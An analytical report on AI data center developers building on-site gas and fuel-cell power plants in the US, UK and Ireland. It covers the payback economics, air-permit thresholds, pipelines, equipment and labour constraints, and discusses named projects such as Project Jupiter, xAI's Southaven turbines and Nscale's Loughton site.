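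The $100 billion is harder to accept as a general figure. It is the revenue of a company such as Anthropic, which sells the use of its own models, not of whoever owns the building or the power plant. It is also a maximum, since it assumes that customers buy nearly everything the site can produce at current prices. Computers used to train the next model bring in no revenue directly. Gross profit also leaves out research costs. Finally, the calculation attributes all the site's income to the power plant, which is reasonable only if the chips, buildings and customers are ready and only power is missing.

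SemiAnalysis, which published the estimate and sells research to this industry, used a much lower figure nine months earlier. Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud company, which rents out computers, takes in $10–12 billion a year per GW. At that rate, the plant costs five to six months of revenue. Recovering that cost from profit would take longer, because the company also has to pay for the chips.

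A landlord that owns the building and leases it to a cloud company earns far less. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) puts the capital cost of a large data center at about $12 million per MW, presumably excluding chips. If annual rent after expenses is 10% of that cost, the landlord earns $1.2 billion per GW a year and needs 4.2 years to recover $5 billion. At 15%, it needs 2.8 years. A landlord that relies on the rent earned before the grid connection arrives to pay for a plant will therefore lose money unless the connection is at least three or four years away, or the plant still has value once the site is connected.

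So the landlord has to get the tenant to pay for the power plant. Developers that include the plant in the project commonly spend more than $20 million per MW, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At the same 10% return, the rent would rise from $1.2 billion to $2 billion per GW a year. The extra $0.8 billion is 7–8% of a cloud company's revenue, which it may gladly pay to start a few years earlier. A landlord without a tenant is in a much weaker position, since it would be risking $5 billion without knowing whether it will find one.

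The date a data center gets power matters more than the cost of the electricity. Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100–165 per MWh in the US, compared with $90–95 from the grid. For a data center drawing a steady 1 GW, the difference is at most about $660 million a year. But the bank spreads the cost of the plant over ten years. At $2,000 per kW with 50% extra capacity, the equipment adds about $40 per MWh before interest if its cost is spread over ten years, and about $134 if it is spread over three. A plant that only fills a three-year gap is expensive unless the owner can resell it or find another use for it.

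The payback periods above also assume a long wait for a grid connection. If the utility offers a flexible connection in two years and engines take 18 months, the gas plant gains only six months. For an AI cloud, those six months are worth $5–6 billion in revenue per GW, which is about the price of the plant, but much less in profit. The company would probably do better to take the flexible connection. A developer with $90 billion of gross profit at stake would still build the plant, if that estimate is right.

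### The same calculation with European gas prices

Rabobank's US estimate assumes a gas price of $4.00–4.50 per million British thermal units (BTU). European prices are higher and fluctuate widely, so the table uses two assumed prices, $10 and $15 per million BTU (roughly €30 and €45 per MWh of gas). An engine that uses 8,500 BTU per kilowatt-hour would burn about $36 of gas per MWh of electricity in the US, $85 at the lower European price and $128 at the higher one.

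Using European gas to supply a steady 1 GW would add about $0.43 billion or $0.80 billion a year to costs. The table subtracts this added cost from each company's yearly income and keeps the cost of the plant at $5 billion. It excludes the extra electricity for cooling.

| Who earns the income | Yearly income per GW | Payback, US gas | Payback, gas at $10 | Payback, gas at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
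| AI company selling the use of its models | $90 billion gross profit | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| AI cloud renting out computers | $11 billion revenue | 5.5 months | 5.7 months | 5.9 months |
| Landlord | $1.2 billion rent | 4.2 years | 6.5 years | 12.5 years |

The price of gas makes almost no difference to an AI company and little to a cloud company, so high gas prices alone are a weak explanation for any reluctance among AI companies to build gas plants in Europe. High prices could ruin a data center landlord that had to absorb the extra cost. A European landlord would therefore need a lease that makes the tenant pay for the fuel.

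Putting these gas prices into Rabobank's estimate gives an on-site power cost of about $150–215 per MWh at $10 and $190–260 at $15. Large plants in the EU and UK also pay for their carbon emissions. An engine of this kind emits about 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so every €10 per tonne on the carbon price adds about €4.50 per MWh. A data center that buys from the grid avoids only part of the extra cost when gas is expensive, because gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity in much of Europe.

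## Building an on-site gas plant in the United States: steps and projects

Vantage Data Centers, which leases data centers to technology companies, has run a site in Virginia entirely on gas since September 2025. The local utility had told Vantage that the site would have to wait many years for a grid connection, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Vantage brought in eight gas turbines by truck to power the site and plans to connect it to the grid eventually.

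This is the clearest US case of a grid delay leading to a gas plant, because the company built the plant after the utility gave it an answer. The turbines run day and night, and some residents who live a few hundred feet away say they sound like jet engines.

A plant with eight turbines is small by current standards. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a developer needs a tenant and finance, permits, gas, equipment, workers, and an electrical system that stays stable without the grid before a large plant can run. Problems with finance, permits or gas held up all the stalled projects described below.

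### Tenant and finance

An off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per GW of computers, and manufacturers want deposits early. Lenders want to see a long-term contract with a customer who is sure to pay, but customers want a believable schedule and design before they sign. The developer can't offer a believable schedule until it has paid for a place in the manufacturer's queue, and it needs the lenders' money to do that.

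Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas was meant to be the "world's largest private power grid", and the company's website describes it as under construction. But Cleanview reported in June 2026 that satellite images had shown no noticeable construction activity for months. Fermi had no tenant and couldn't raise the money to build without one.

Elon Musk's xAI avoided the problem by building power plants for its own computers, probably with shareholders' money, so it didn't have to convince a tenant or a bank. Other developers include the plant in the lease, which gives the tenant a single company to hold responsible if the power is late. Some tenants instead sign one contract for the building and another for the power, as Oracle has done at some of the sites it is developing for OpenAI. The risk is that either the building or the power is late and the tenant still has to pay for the other.

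Specialist power companies now take on part of the cost, so the developer needs less capital of its own. VoltaGrid, for example, supplies electricity under long contracts that guarantee capacity and uptime, and it can truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready. But these power companies presumably also want customers with good credit. Microsoft's agreement with the oil company Chevron for a 2.7 GW plant in west Texas is much easier to finance than Fermi's project because both companies are financially strong.

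### How air permits work

US air permitting starts with a plant's potential to emit, the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. For a gas plant, the pollutants that matter most are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx). NOx irritates the lungs and helps form smog. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the main thresholds and standards, and state or local agencies usually issue the permits.

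The table gives the main types of permit, as Holbrook and colleagues describe them. Amounts are in US tons per year.

| Potential to emit | Permit | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Below every major-source threshold | Minor-source construction permit | At least 30 days of public comment; the state decides how much modeling it wants |
| 100 tons or more of any pollutant | Title V operating permit, on top of the construction permit | Monitoring, reporting and fees; the developer applies within 12 months of starting up |
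| 250 tons or more of any pollutant, or 100 for a combined-cycle plant | Major-source construction permit | Best available pollution controls, air-quality modeling, usually a year of monitoring data, public comment |
| 10 to 100 tons or more, where the air already fails a federal standard | Nonattainment permit | The lowest emission rate achievable, plus 1.1 to 1.5 tons of cuts bought from other local sources for each ton emitted |

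Developers try hardest to avoid the major-source review. By law, the permitting agency must decide within a year of receiving a complete application, but there are no national figures on how long decisions take. Gathering a year of monitoring data can also delay the application.

Holbrook and colleagues use the example of an engine or turbine with good pollution controls that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a plant running at full output all year would reach the 250-ton threshold at about 259 MW. A 1,000 MW plant would emit about 966 tons, so it would need machines that emit only about a quarter as much per kilowatt-hour to stay below the threshold.

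The owner of a plant that could exceed the threshold can instead accept an enforceable cap on hours, fuel or emissions that keeps the plant below it. This is called a "synthetic minor" plant. The approach suits on-site plants because their potential to emit includes spare machines, which the owner doesn't expect to run all the time. But an owner who later wants to relax the cap must go through the full major-source review as if the plant were new, which could be a serious problem for a data center that grows faster than planned.

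A plant that stays below the threshold still needs pollution controls. Under an EPA rule from January 2026, new large turbines that run continuously must operate from their first day with selective catalytic reduction, equipment that removes most of the NOx from the exhaust. Some turbines also need water to keep NOx down, and a steady supply can be difficult to get in a desert.

### A nitrogen oxide cap in New Mexico

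Project Jupiter is a campus with 1.3 GW of computers that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico. In November 2025 the developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, applied for permits for two gas plants, called East and West, and sized each to stay just below the 250-ton threshold. The West plant alone was to have 54 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,677 MW.

The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year. The developer asked for a cap of 248.90 tons, 1.1 tons below the threshold. If emissions rise in step with output, the cap would let the plant produce about 48% of its maximum over a year, the same as running every turbine at full power for 4,185 of the year's 8,760 hours. This could still work for a data center that runs constantly, because the plants had spare capacity. East was even larger than West, so together they had more than 3.3 GW of turbines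 for 1.3 GW of computers. Many of the turbines would have been idle or running well below full power at any given time.

New Mexico's Environment Department objected that it couldn't in practice enforce a limit so close to the threshold. An error of less than half a percent in measuring emissions could have hidden a violation. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, 2% below the threshold. The department then accepted the applications as complete and announced that it intended to approve them.

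The two plants together could still have emitted 490 tons, almost twice the threshold for one plant. The plan therefore also relied on regulators treating East and West as separate sources of pollution, although they would have served the same campus.

More than 7,000 public comments led the state to move its decision from 22 April to 21 July 2026 to make time for a hearing (Prokop, 2026, *New Mexico delays decision on data center air permits*). On 27 April, without waiting for the hearing, the developer withdrew both applications and announced that it would use 2.45 GW of fuel cells instead.

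### Fuel cells as a way around the permit problem

According to Holbrook and colleagues, Project Jupiter would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year with fuel cells, about 92% less than with the two turbine plants. Oracle (2026) gives the same percentage and says the fuel cells would also replace the planned diesel generators.

Accounts differ on why the plan changed. Oracle's *We’ve overhauled Project Jupiter’s power plan* (2026) presents the change as a response to the community and a clearer way to comply with the state's clean energy law. Holbrook and colleagues call it an emergency switch that permit delays forced on the company. The timing supports their explanation, since the developer withdrew the turbine applications after the state agreed to a hearing, but both motives could have contributed.

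The fuel cells didn't end Project Jupiter's delays. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group in Santa Fe, asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to stop the air-permit hearing due to begin on 14 September, and the court paused it in August. Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* that the justices unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the group's challenge on 17 September.

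State staff noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in the latest modeling of the fuel-cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). A day after that article appeared, Oracle announced another redesign in *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, partly in response to the Environment Department's technical questions.

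In early November, Project Jupiter's developer gave up its right to an air permit decision by 23 November, and the state asked to postpone a hearing planned for 7 December (Willis, 2026, *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*). This was the first time the developers themselves had wanted more time (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing*). The buildings already standing on the campus had no power.

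The developers had argued the opposite in August, when their lawyer told the state that they would lose $325 million a month from November if the hearing was late, KANW (2026) reported. That comes to $3.9 billion a year, or $3 billion per GW of computers. The lawyer wanted an early hearing and so had a strong reason to choose a high figure. Still, the figure is more than a landlord would normally earn and well below an AI cloud company's revenue, so it isn't an absurd estimate of what a missing power supply costs.

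In New Jersey, the AI cloud company Nebius made the same switch. It had signed a $17.4 billion deal with Microsoft in September 2025 to deliver computing in nine stages, seven of which depended on a 400 MW gas plant starting up in 2026. By June 2026 Nebius was struggling to get an air permit for the plant, according to Cleanview. It has since replaced the plant with 328 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy under a ten-year power agreement, citing faster installation and easier permits. The switch reduces the permit problem but doesn't show that Nebius delivered the seven stages on time.

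Fuel cells can still meet local opposition. AEP Ohio's 72.9 MW installation for an Amazon data center in Hilliard stayed below the major-source thresholds but needed an air permit and separate site approval. The city appealed the air permit in November 2025.

In Texas, fuel cell plants can get an air permit within weeks. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW plant whose developer paid a $900 fee and had its authorization 26 days after the state received the application. A standard permit like this one confirms only that the equipment meets preset emission limits, not that the developer has a tenant, money, machines or gas. It is therefore poor evidence that a plant will be built, whereas an air permit that took a year of work to get is good evidence.

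### Choosing the state: xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Air permit rules differ by state, so developers choose their state carefully. Virginia requires a permit for any plant that could emit more than 40 tons of NOx a year, and some California districts require pollution controls once emissions reach 10 pounds a day. Texas has standardized permits, but location within the state also matters. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air fails the federal ozone standard, the major-source threshold for NOx is 25 tons a year rather than 250, which gives developers another reason to build in remote west Texas.

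xAI found a way to choose between two states without moving its computers. In 2024 it trucked mobile gas turbines to Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the local authority, Shelby County, later issued a permit for turbines there. For the next data center, Colossus 2, it picked a site in Memphis a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. An xAI affiliate bought a former power company site on the other side, in Southaven, in July 2025 and put the turbines there. The air permit was then Mississippi's decision instead of Shelby County's.

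Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit, under a state rule that covered turbines mounted on trailers. A federal rule also exempts portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year. But the EPA confirmed in January 2026 that turbines burning 10 million BTU of fuel an hour or more fall under a federal emission standard, so the federal exemption works only for piston engines. A turbine at that threshold generates about 1 MW, so nearly any turbine a data center would use is above it.

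The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI, accusing it of running the Southaven turbines unlawfully. In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant there with 41 turbines. The permit allows xAI to keep generating power, but it doesn't settle whether the turbines could lawfully run before it was granted. Holbrook and colleagues report that the exemption was still under challenge in federal court in September 2026.

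The case matters to other developers because they would benefit greatly from running for a year without a permit. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which is helping to represent the NAACP, told AFP that a loss for the NAACP would encourage data centers across the country to do the same (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, 2026). If the NAACP wins, developers could still run portable piston engines without a permit for up to a year, but not turbines.

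### Gas supply

As well as a nearby pipeline, a developer needs a firm contract, which guarantees delivery of gas up to a daily maximum at a particular point. With an interruptible contract, the pipeline company can cut the supply when the line is full, which tends to happen in cold weather, when homes need gas too. An off-grid data center also has to keep running if the pipeline fails, so it may need a second line, gas stored on site or engines that can burn another fuel.

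Gas contracts can show how much of a project is real. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a campus called Nexus Hubbard. That is enough to run about 750 MW of engines, the amount the developer has ordered. The air permit application covers 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. The developer may sign more gas contracts later, but a count based on permit applications would currently include 4,480 MW for which it has neither ordered engines nor contracted gas.

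Building a pipeline is easiest in Texas, where a line that stays within the state needs approval mainly from one agency, the Texas Railroad Commission. Some data center developers there build their own. Trailblazer Infrastructure has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension to its site in Sweetwater, which is little compared with the cost of a large power plant. But the owner of a purely private line can't force anyone to sell land for it, so one unwilling landowner can make the developer change the route.

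Interstate pipelines need approval from FERC. In Louisiana, another Energy Transfer company expects a 13-mile line to new power plants to take 19 months, from its application in July 2026 to February 2028. The plants will belong to the utility Entergy and supply Meta's Hyperion data center through the grid, but the schedule is still a useful guide for on-site plants. A developer who orders engines with a 12-month delivery time could easily receive them before the pipeline is ready.

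Energy Transfer needs to build a pipeline of about 17 miles to Project Jupiter's campus, and part of the route crosses state trust land. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026. She refused again in July after the company asked her to reconsider (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). She objected that the pipeline would earn the state very little and could harm the environment (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

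The contract called for gas by 15 August 2026. The day before, the pipeline company moved the date to 1 February 2027, a delay Stan (2026) also covers in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. Holbrook and colleagues compared the project with 33 similar ones and found that FERC had never approved a pipeline as quickly as the new date required. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the whole plant in mid-2028. Quick approval became less likely in October, when the state's attorney general called FERC's review of the pipeline inadequate (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

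The pipeline also delayed the air permit. New Energy Economy argued to the Supreme Court that a hearing on the power plant made no sense before the pipeline had its own approvals, News From The States reported. The court eventually rejected the group's challenge, but the hearing did not take place in September as scheduled.

Oracle has considered trucking gas to the campus, as it has done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Trucks could supply enough gas to start up a small part of the site. If the fuel cells turn 53% of the gas's energy into electricity and a tanker carries about 830 million BTU of liquefied gas, 100 MW would need about 19 deliveries a day. The full 2,450 MW would need more than 450, or one about every three minutes. The fuel cells also need an air permit, however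 the gas is delivered.

### Equipment

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is much further along than Project Jupiter. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues described it as about to start operating. It has 1.4 GW of computers and more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each to power them.

The two campuses are useful to compare because they are about the same size and have the same tenant. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle for the two total more than $150 billion, so a lack of money did not delay the New Mexico campus. Texas had simpler rules for permits and pipelines. The Texas campus also used a different kind of machine, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the state.

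The engines ordered for the 2.3 GW Shackelford plant equal about two-thirds of what INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, could build in 2025 (about 3.5 GW). INNIO plans to reach around 10 GW a year by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times its 2024 level. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier.

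Some turbine orders aren't tied to a specific data center. Speculators without a site have paid deposits for turbines, hoping to sell their place in the manufacturer's line, and turbines from failed projects have begun to appear on a secondary market. A firm equipment order is still better evidence than a permit that a plant will be built, because it costs more, but it shows only that someone will own the equipment, not where it will run.

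Generators also can't power the computers without transformers and switchgear to connect them. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger constraint than the generators. Data centers use much of the same equipment inside their buildings, so a developer building both the gas plant and the data center has to divide the supplies it can get between them.

### Staff

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that data center construction in the US will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Building an on-site power plant adds to the demand for workers. On a campus with 1 GW of computers, it can occupy a fifth to a quarter of the workers on site at the busiest time.

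The type of plant determines which workers it needs. The 1,875 MW Guernsey combined-cycle plant in Ohio, which supplies the grid, needed nearly 1,000 workers at the peak of construction. Combined-cycle plants depend on boilermakers, who assemble the high-pressure parts, and the US has only about 10,200 of them. A piston-engine plant, like the one in Shackelford County, needs no boilermakers but many electricians, who are also the largest trade in building the data center. Developers can have electrical rooms assembled in a factory, which cuts the hours that licensed electricians spend on site by about 85%.

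A plant also needs workers after it opens. Jenbacher engines can require major work after 60,000 or 80,000 running hours, which is 7.5 to 10 years at 8,000 hours a year. If more than 500 engines start within a few months of each other, they will all be due for overhaul at about the same time, so the operator has to spread the work over several years. Bloom Energy does most of the installation and maintenance of its fuel cells itself, so a company like Nebius does not have to find specialists.

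### Running without the grid

Sudden changes in the computers' power demand can damage the machines that generate their electricity. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Jumps like these can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and wear it out early. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the jumps. The site kept running, so the problem can be solved, but it was harder than xAI had expected.

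Changes in demand can also make it harder to comply with the air permit. Modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their full output, or about 35% with upgrades. When many computers pause at once, the turbines can fall below that level, and NOx and carbon monoxide emissions rise sharply. The developer has to allow for this in the permit application or use batteries to keep the turbines above that level.

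Fuel cells can't follow sudden changes by themselves either. They rely on supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very fast. Holbrook and colleagues estimate, from conversations with people in the industry, that Bloom installs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, Project Jupiter would need about 1,600 MW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW at the largest existing installation. Fuel cells may have made the campus easier to permit, but nobody has tested this arrangement at close to that size.

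### Amazon and Microsoft in west Texas

Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that Amazon is behind a planned 7.65 GW gas plant in Pecos County, which could become the largest ever built in the US. It would have more than three times the capacity of the Shackelford plant. The plant got its air permits in January 2026, and Amazon received construction permits in August. By then, satellite images showed that workers had started clearing the land. Cleanview, which Thomas runs, matched the documents to Amazon, which confirmed the link.

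For about seven months after it got its air permits, the plant had no publicly known customer. Fermi's lack of a tenant was a real problem, but other projects with no tenant named in public records may be keeping theirs secret. Publicity is an equally poor guide to which projects get built. Novva's gas-powered data center in West Jordan, Utah, recently began operating with almost no media attention, and Thomas counts it among the largest of its kind in the country.

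Day and Chediak (2026) reported in August, in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, that Chevron is building the 2.7 GW plant for Microsoft on 2,000 acres about 30 miles west of Amazon's site. Amazon's plans could still change, since the company was also looking at solar power and batteries for its site.

Day and Chediak attribute the general move to on-site gas to the years data centers have to wait for a grid connection, but they don't report that either company asked for one in west Texas and got a late date. Plentiful gas and the state's usually quick approval of such projects could also have drawn the companies there, though these reasons explain the choice of Texas better than the choice to do without the grid. With 438 GW of large loads waiting to connect in the state, it is reasonable to infer that grid delay was a reason for both plants.

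The evidence is better for a smaller project nearby. Liberty Energy and its partner PowerBridge plan a 2 GW campus in west Texas, with more than 300 MW of generation in the first phase, due in late 2027. Liberty told investors that the site would start on its own power and could connect to the grid in 2028.

The table gives the latest evidence on each main project. In the last column, "documented" means a source links that project to a late grid connection.

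| Project | Status and date of latest evidence | Main obstacle | Grid delay as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Virginia | Running on eight turbines (June 2026) | Complaints about noise | Documented: the utility said it couldn't connect the site for many years |
| xAI, Memphis and Southaven | Running; permanent Southaven plant approved, exemption still in court (September 2026) | Lawsuit over turbines without a permit | Inferred; the documented reason is speed |
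| Fermi America, Texas | No noticeable construction for months (June 2026) | No tenant | Inferred |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Buildings without power; state and developers seeking a later permit hearing (November 2026) | Pipeline and air permit | Inferred; Oracle has explained the choice of fuel cells, not the choice to go off-grid |
| Nebius, New Jersey | Gas plant replaced by 328 MW of fuel cells (September 2026) | Air permit for the original plant | Inferred |
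| OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | About to start operating (September 2026) | None reported | Inferred |
| Amazon, Pecos County, Texas | Permits issued, land clearing under way (August 2026) | None reported | Inferred |
| Microsoft and Chevron, west Texas | Under construction (August 2026) | None reported | Inferred |

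## On-site gas projects in the UK, Ireland and continental Europe

In early 2026, Global Energy Monitor knew of no UK data center that used a gas-fired power plant as its main energy source (Vickers, 2026, *Why Gas-Powered Data Centres Could Soon Be Coming To Britain*). But many British developers have begun to approach the gas networks, and a campus in Dublin already runs on its own engines. Most of these projects are far smaller than those in Texas, though a developer in Bedfordshire is planning a gas plant for a 1 GW site.

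### Getting a gas connection in Britain

National Gas runs Britain's high-pressure transmission pipelines, and regional companies such as Cadent run the distribution networks that supply homes and most businesses. A data center can connect to either and burn the gas in turbines or engines, or use it in fuel cells, as the law firm BCLP explains. The developer first asks the network company whether nearby pipes can carry enough gas, then formally applies and signs a connection agreement before the link to the site is built.

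A new gas connection typically takes six to 24 months, according to an April 2026 statement by Future Energy Networks (FEN), the gas networks' trade body, reported in World Pipelines. A data center takes about two years to build, so the gas should usually arrive before the building is ready. In September 2025, FEN gave the energy news service Argus a shorter range of six to 12 months, so a cautious developer would plan for the longer one.

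FEN contrasts this with a wait of up to 15 years for electricity, but that is an extreme case, and FEN's members benefit when data centers choose gas. National Gas' *Reliable, scalable gas connections for data centre demand* also advertises gas as a faster way to get power. Vickers cites a more useful estimate from the energy research group Ember, which puts the average wait for a data center's grid connection at around nine years, still more than four times as long as the slowest typical gas connection.

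Developers made 113 enquiries about gas for data centers in 2024 and 2025, according to New Power's *Gas networks claim data centre connection inquiries tripled in 2025*. If enquiries tripled in 2025, they rose from about 28 to about 85. FEN acknowledges that some enquiries are speculative and that several may concern the same connection. By April 2026 the networks were processing 46 applications and had secured seven connections.

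Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) counted about 117 active cases in June, from enquiries to formal applications, mostly on the distribution networks. Ofgem understands that the increase comes mainly from data centers that want to start operating before their electricity connection is ready, which supports the view that grid delay is driving developers to gas. But Ofgem got its data from the gas networks, so the count isn't an independent check on FEN's figures. The cases could also lead to far fewer than 117 power plants.

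The transmission network had attracted less interest. National Gas told Vickers that it had received eight enquiries, seven of them for sites in the south of England, and that no formal application had gone live. It understood that these developers might use gas as their only source of power at first, then keep their gas plants for backup or to help balance the grid once they had an electricity connection.

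Howard Forster, Cadent's chief operating officer, gave Vickers a different explanation. He suspects that many data centers will want both gas and electricity from the beginning, as other large industrial users do, because two sources are more reliable than one. He agrees that gas lets some projects start sooner, but if he is right about reliability, some developers would apply for gas even where the grid could connect them quickly.

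### What seven gas connections could generate

The seven secured connections have a combined capacity of 15.4 TWh of gas, which FEN equates to heating 1.3 million homes. That is about 11,800 kilowatt-hours per home, close to what a typical British home uses in a year, so the 15.4 TWh is almost certainly an annual figure.

At 40–50% efficiency, 15.4 TWh of gas a year would produce 6.2–7.7 TWh of electricity. That is equivalent to 0.7–0.9 GW running constantly, or an average of 100–125 MW for each connection. Output could be slightly higher because, according to Argus, developers would most likely install combined-cycle plants or plants that also supply heat. A large combined-cycle plant with 60% efficiency would produce 9.2 TWh from the same gas, or just over 1 GW of constant output.

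These figures assume that the plants use all the gas they have secured. Plants that developers keep mainly for backup would generate much less.

If the plants have the same 35–43% margins as the two 200 MW designs described earlier, their nameplate capacity would be about 1–1.3 GW. That is less than 1% of BloombergNEF's US count, but substantial compared with the roughly 2 GW of data centers connected in Great Britain.

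The national total may be too low. Cadent told Vickers that it had signed nine connection agreements with data centers in a year, two more than FEN counted across all the networks. Cadent and FEN may define a secured connection differently. Cadent keeps the sites confidential, so it isn't clear whether any of them will rely entirely on gas.

FEN's figures suggest that few enquiries have led to a connection so far. In September 2025, Argus reported six approvals over a 12-month period, and in April 2026 FEN had seven secured connections. The 46 applications in progress are therefore a better guide to possible future connections than the number of enquiries.

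### Loughton

Nscale, a British AI cloud company backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, plans to convert an old scaffolding warehouse in Loughton, Essex, into a £2 billion data center. The site would have 50 MW of computing power, Eastern Eye reports. Microsoft was to be the main tenant and fund a supercomputer there with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90 MW grid connection, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*.

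Nscale first delayed the site's opening from 2026 to early 2027 to get Nvidia's latest processors, according to Eastern Eye. Loughton Town Council was already worried about the electricity supply and asked the company for evidence that the project wouldn't strain the local grid or raise residents' bills.

On 13 July 2026, Pratty reported in Sifted that the grid connection for Nscale's Essex data center would not be ready for the 2027 opening. Nscale was reportedly discussing fuel cells with Bloom Energy, the California company also supplying Nebius in New Jersey. Bloom has already installed fuel cells at a data center in Manchester, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026). Either the Manchester fuel cells aren't that site's main supply or Global Energy Monitor doesn't count fuel cells as power plants.

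Replacing the whole 90 MW connection would take about 300 fuel-cell units of 0.3 MW each. At $3,000–4,000 per kW, they would cost $270–360 million. Running constantly at full power, they would use 1.4–1.6 TWh of gas a year, about a tenth of what all seven secured connections provide. Nscale might need less, since its computers account for only 50 MW.

Bloom can deliver fuel cells in as little as three months, so the gas connection could take longer than the equipment. If Nscale had applied for a gas connection in July 2026, gas would have first arrived between January 2027 and July 2028, based on FEN's typical connection times, so on-site power could also have missed the planned opening.

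By October, Nscale had learned that the grid connection would not come until the 2030s, and Microsoft had ended its involvement in the project, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it remained committed to the site. It was still exploring alternative sources of power three months after its talks with Bloom became public.

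Microsoft declined to comment, and Reuters' report on the withdrawal gave no reason for it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). The late grid connection is the most likely explanation. Microsoft is still working with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and their agreements are worth $44 billion, so the problem was probably the site rather than Nscale.

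Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10–12 billion a year per GW, so 50 MW of computers would bring in $500–600 million. That is more than the fuel cells would cost, so waiting until the 2030s would be very expensive if Nscale had a customer ready. But Microsoft was the only customer publicly linked to the site. Nscale also lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, so it may struggle to pay for a power plant before it finds another tenant.

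Loughton is still the best-documented British case of a grid delay leading a developer to consider on-site gas.

### Quest Park and other British plans

The largest British plan is Quest Park, in a former clay pit near Bedford. Its developer, Questpit, wants to build a 1 GW campus with 720 MW of computers, nearly five times as much as the largest UK site has today. An on-site gas plant would power it, according to Questpit's *Request for a direction under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008* (2026).

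Questpit has a signed agreement for a 200 MW grid connection, due in October 2034. Three high-pressure gas pipelines run about 1.6 km from the site, and National Gas has confirmed that they can supply enough gas to generate more than 1 GW of electricity. At full power all year, the campus would need 17.5–22 TWh of gas, more than all seven secured connections combined.

The delay until 2034 is a clear reason to build a gas plant, but the grid connection will cover only a fifth of the site's demand when it arrives. Under Questpit's current agreement, the plant would have to supply the other 800 MW indefinitely, so it would not be bridge power. Questpit could ask for more grid capacity later.

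That would be hard to reconcile with government policy. The energy minister Michael Shanks told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the government would not support unabated gas (gas without carbon capture) after 2030. He also said the government would be open to data centers building their own power supply.

The government wants at least 95% of Great Britain's electricity to come from clean sources from 2030, in a year with typical weather. If the country generates roughly 300 TWh a year, the target leaves about 15 TWh for other sources. The seven secured gas connections could account for about half of that, if on-site plants count toward the target.

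Politicians and advisers disagree about whether the exception is worth making. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told Vickers that it would be pragmatic to use some gas while cleaner sources are being built. The Labour MP Polly Billington replied that new infrastructure shouldn't be locked into fossil fuels. Quest Park strengthens her objection, because its plant has to run after 2034 and is therefore more than a temporary measure.

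Carbon capture is one way for a plant to keep running after 2030. Enlit reports that AVK, which builds on-site power systems, has a three-year deal with the plant developer Landmark Power Holdings to supply Rolls-Royce gas engines with carbon capture to four data center developments in England. The benefit depends on what happens to the captured carbon dioxide. Drinks makers are short of it, but the carbon dioxide in fizzy drinks soon escapes into the air.

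Another company, Era4, plans to run a data center on methane from a landfill near the village of Broad Oak, according to The National's *Building boom with a twist as UK seeks to emerge* (2026). The plant would use gas that rotting waste already produces instead of fossil gas from a pipeline. Few developers can copy the idea, because it requires a site beside a large landfill and the waste limits the plant's power output.

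### The Dublin microgrid

Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC) turned to on-site power for its campus in northwest Dublin because it was refused a grid connection and had its deposit returned, according to Computer Weekly's *Pure/AVK self-powered Dublin datacentre dodges grid constraints*. AVK's chief executive, Ben Pritchard, recalls Pure DC telling his company, "We may never get a grid connection". AVK then designed a microgrid, a small private network with its own generators and batteries.

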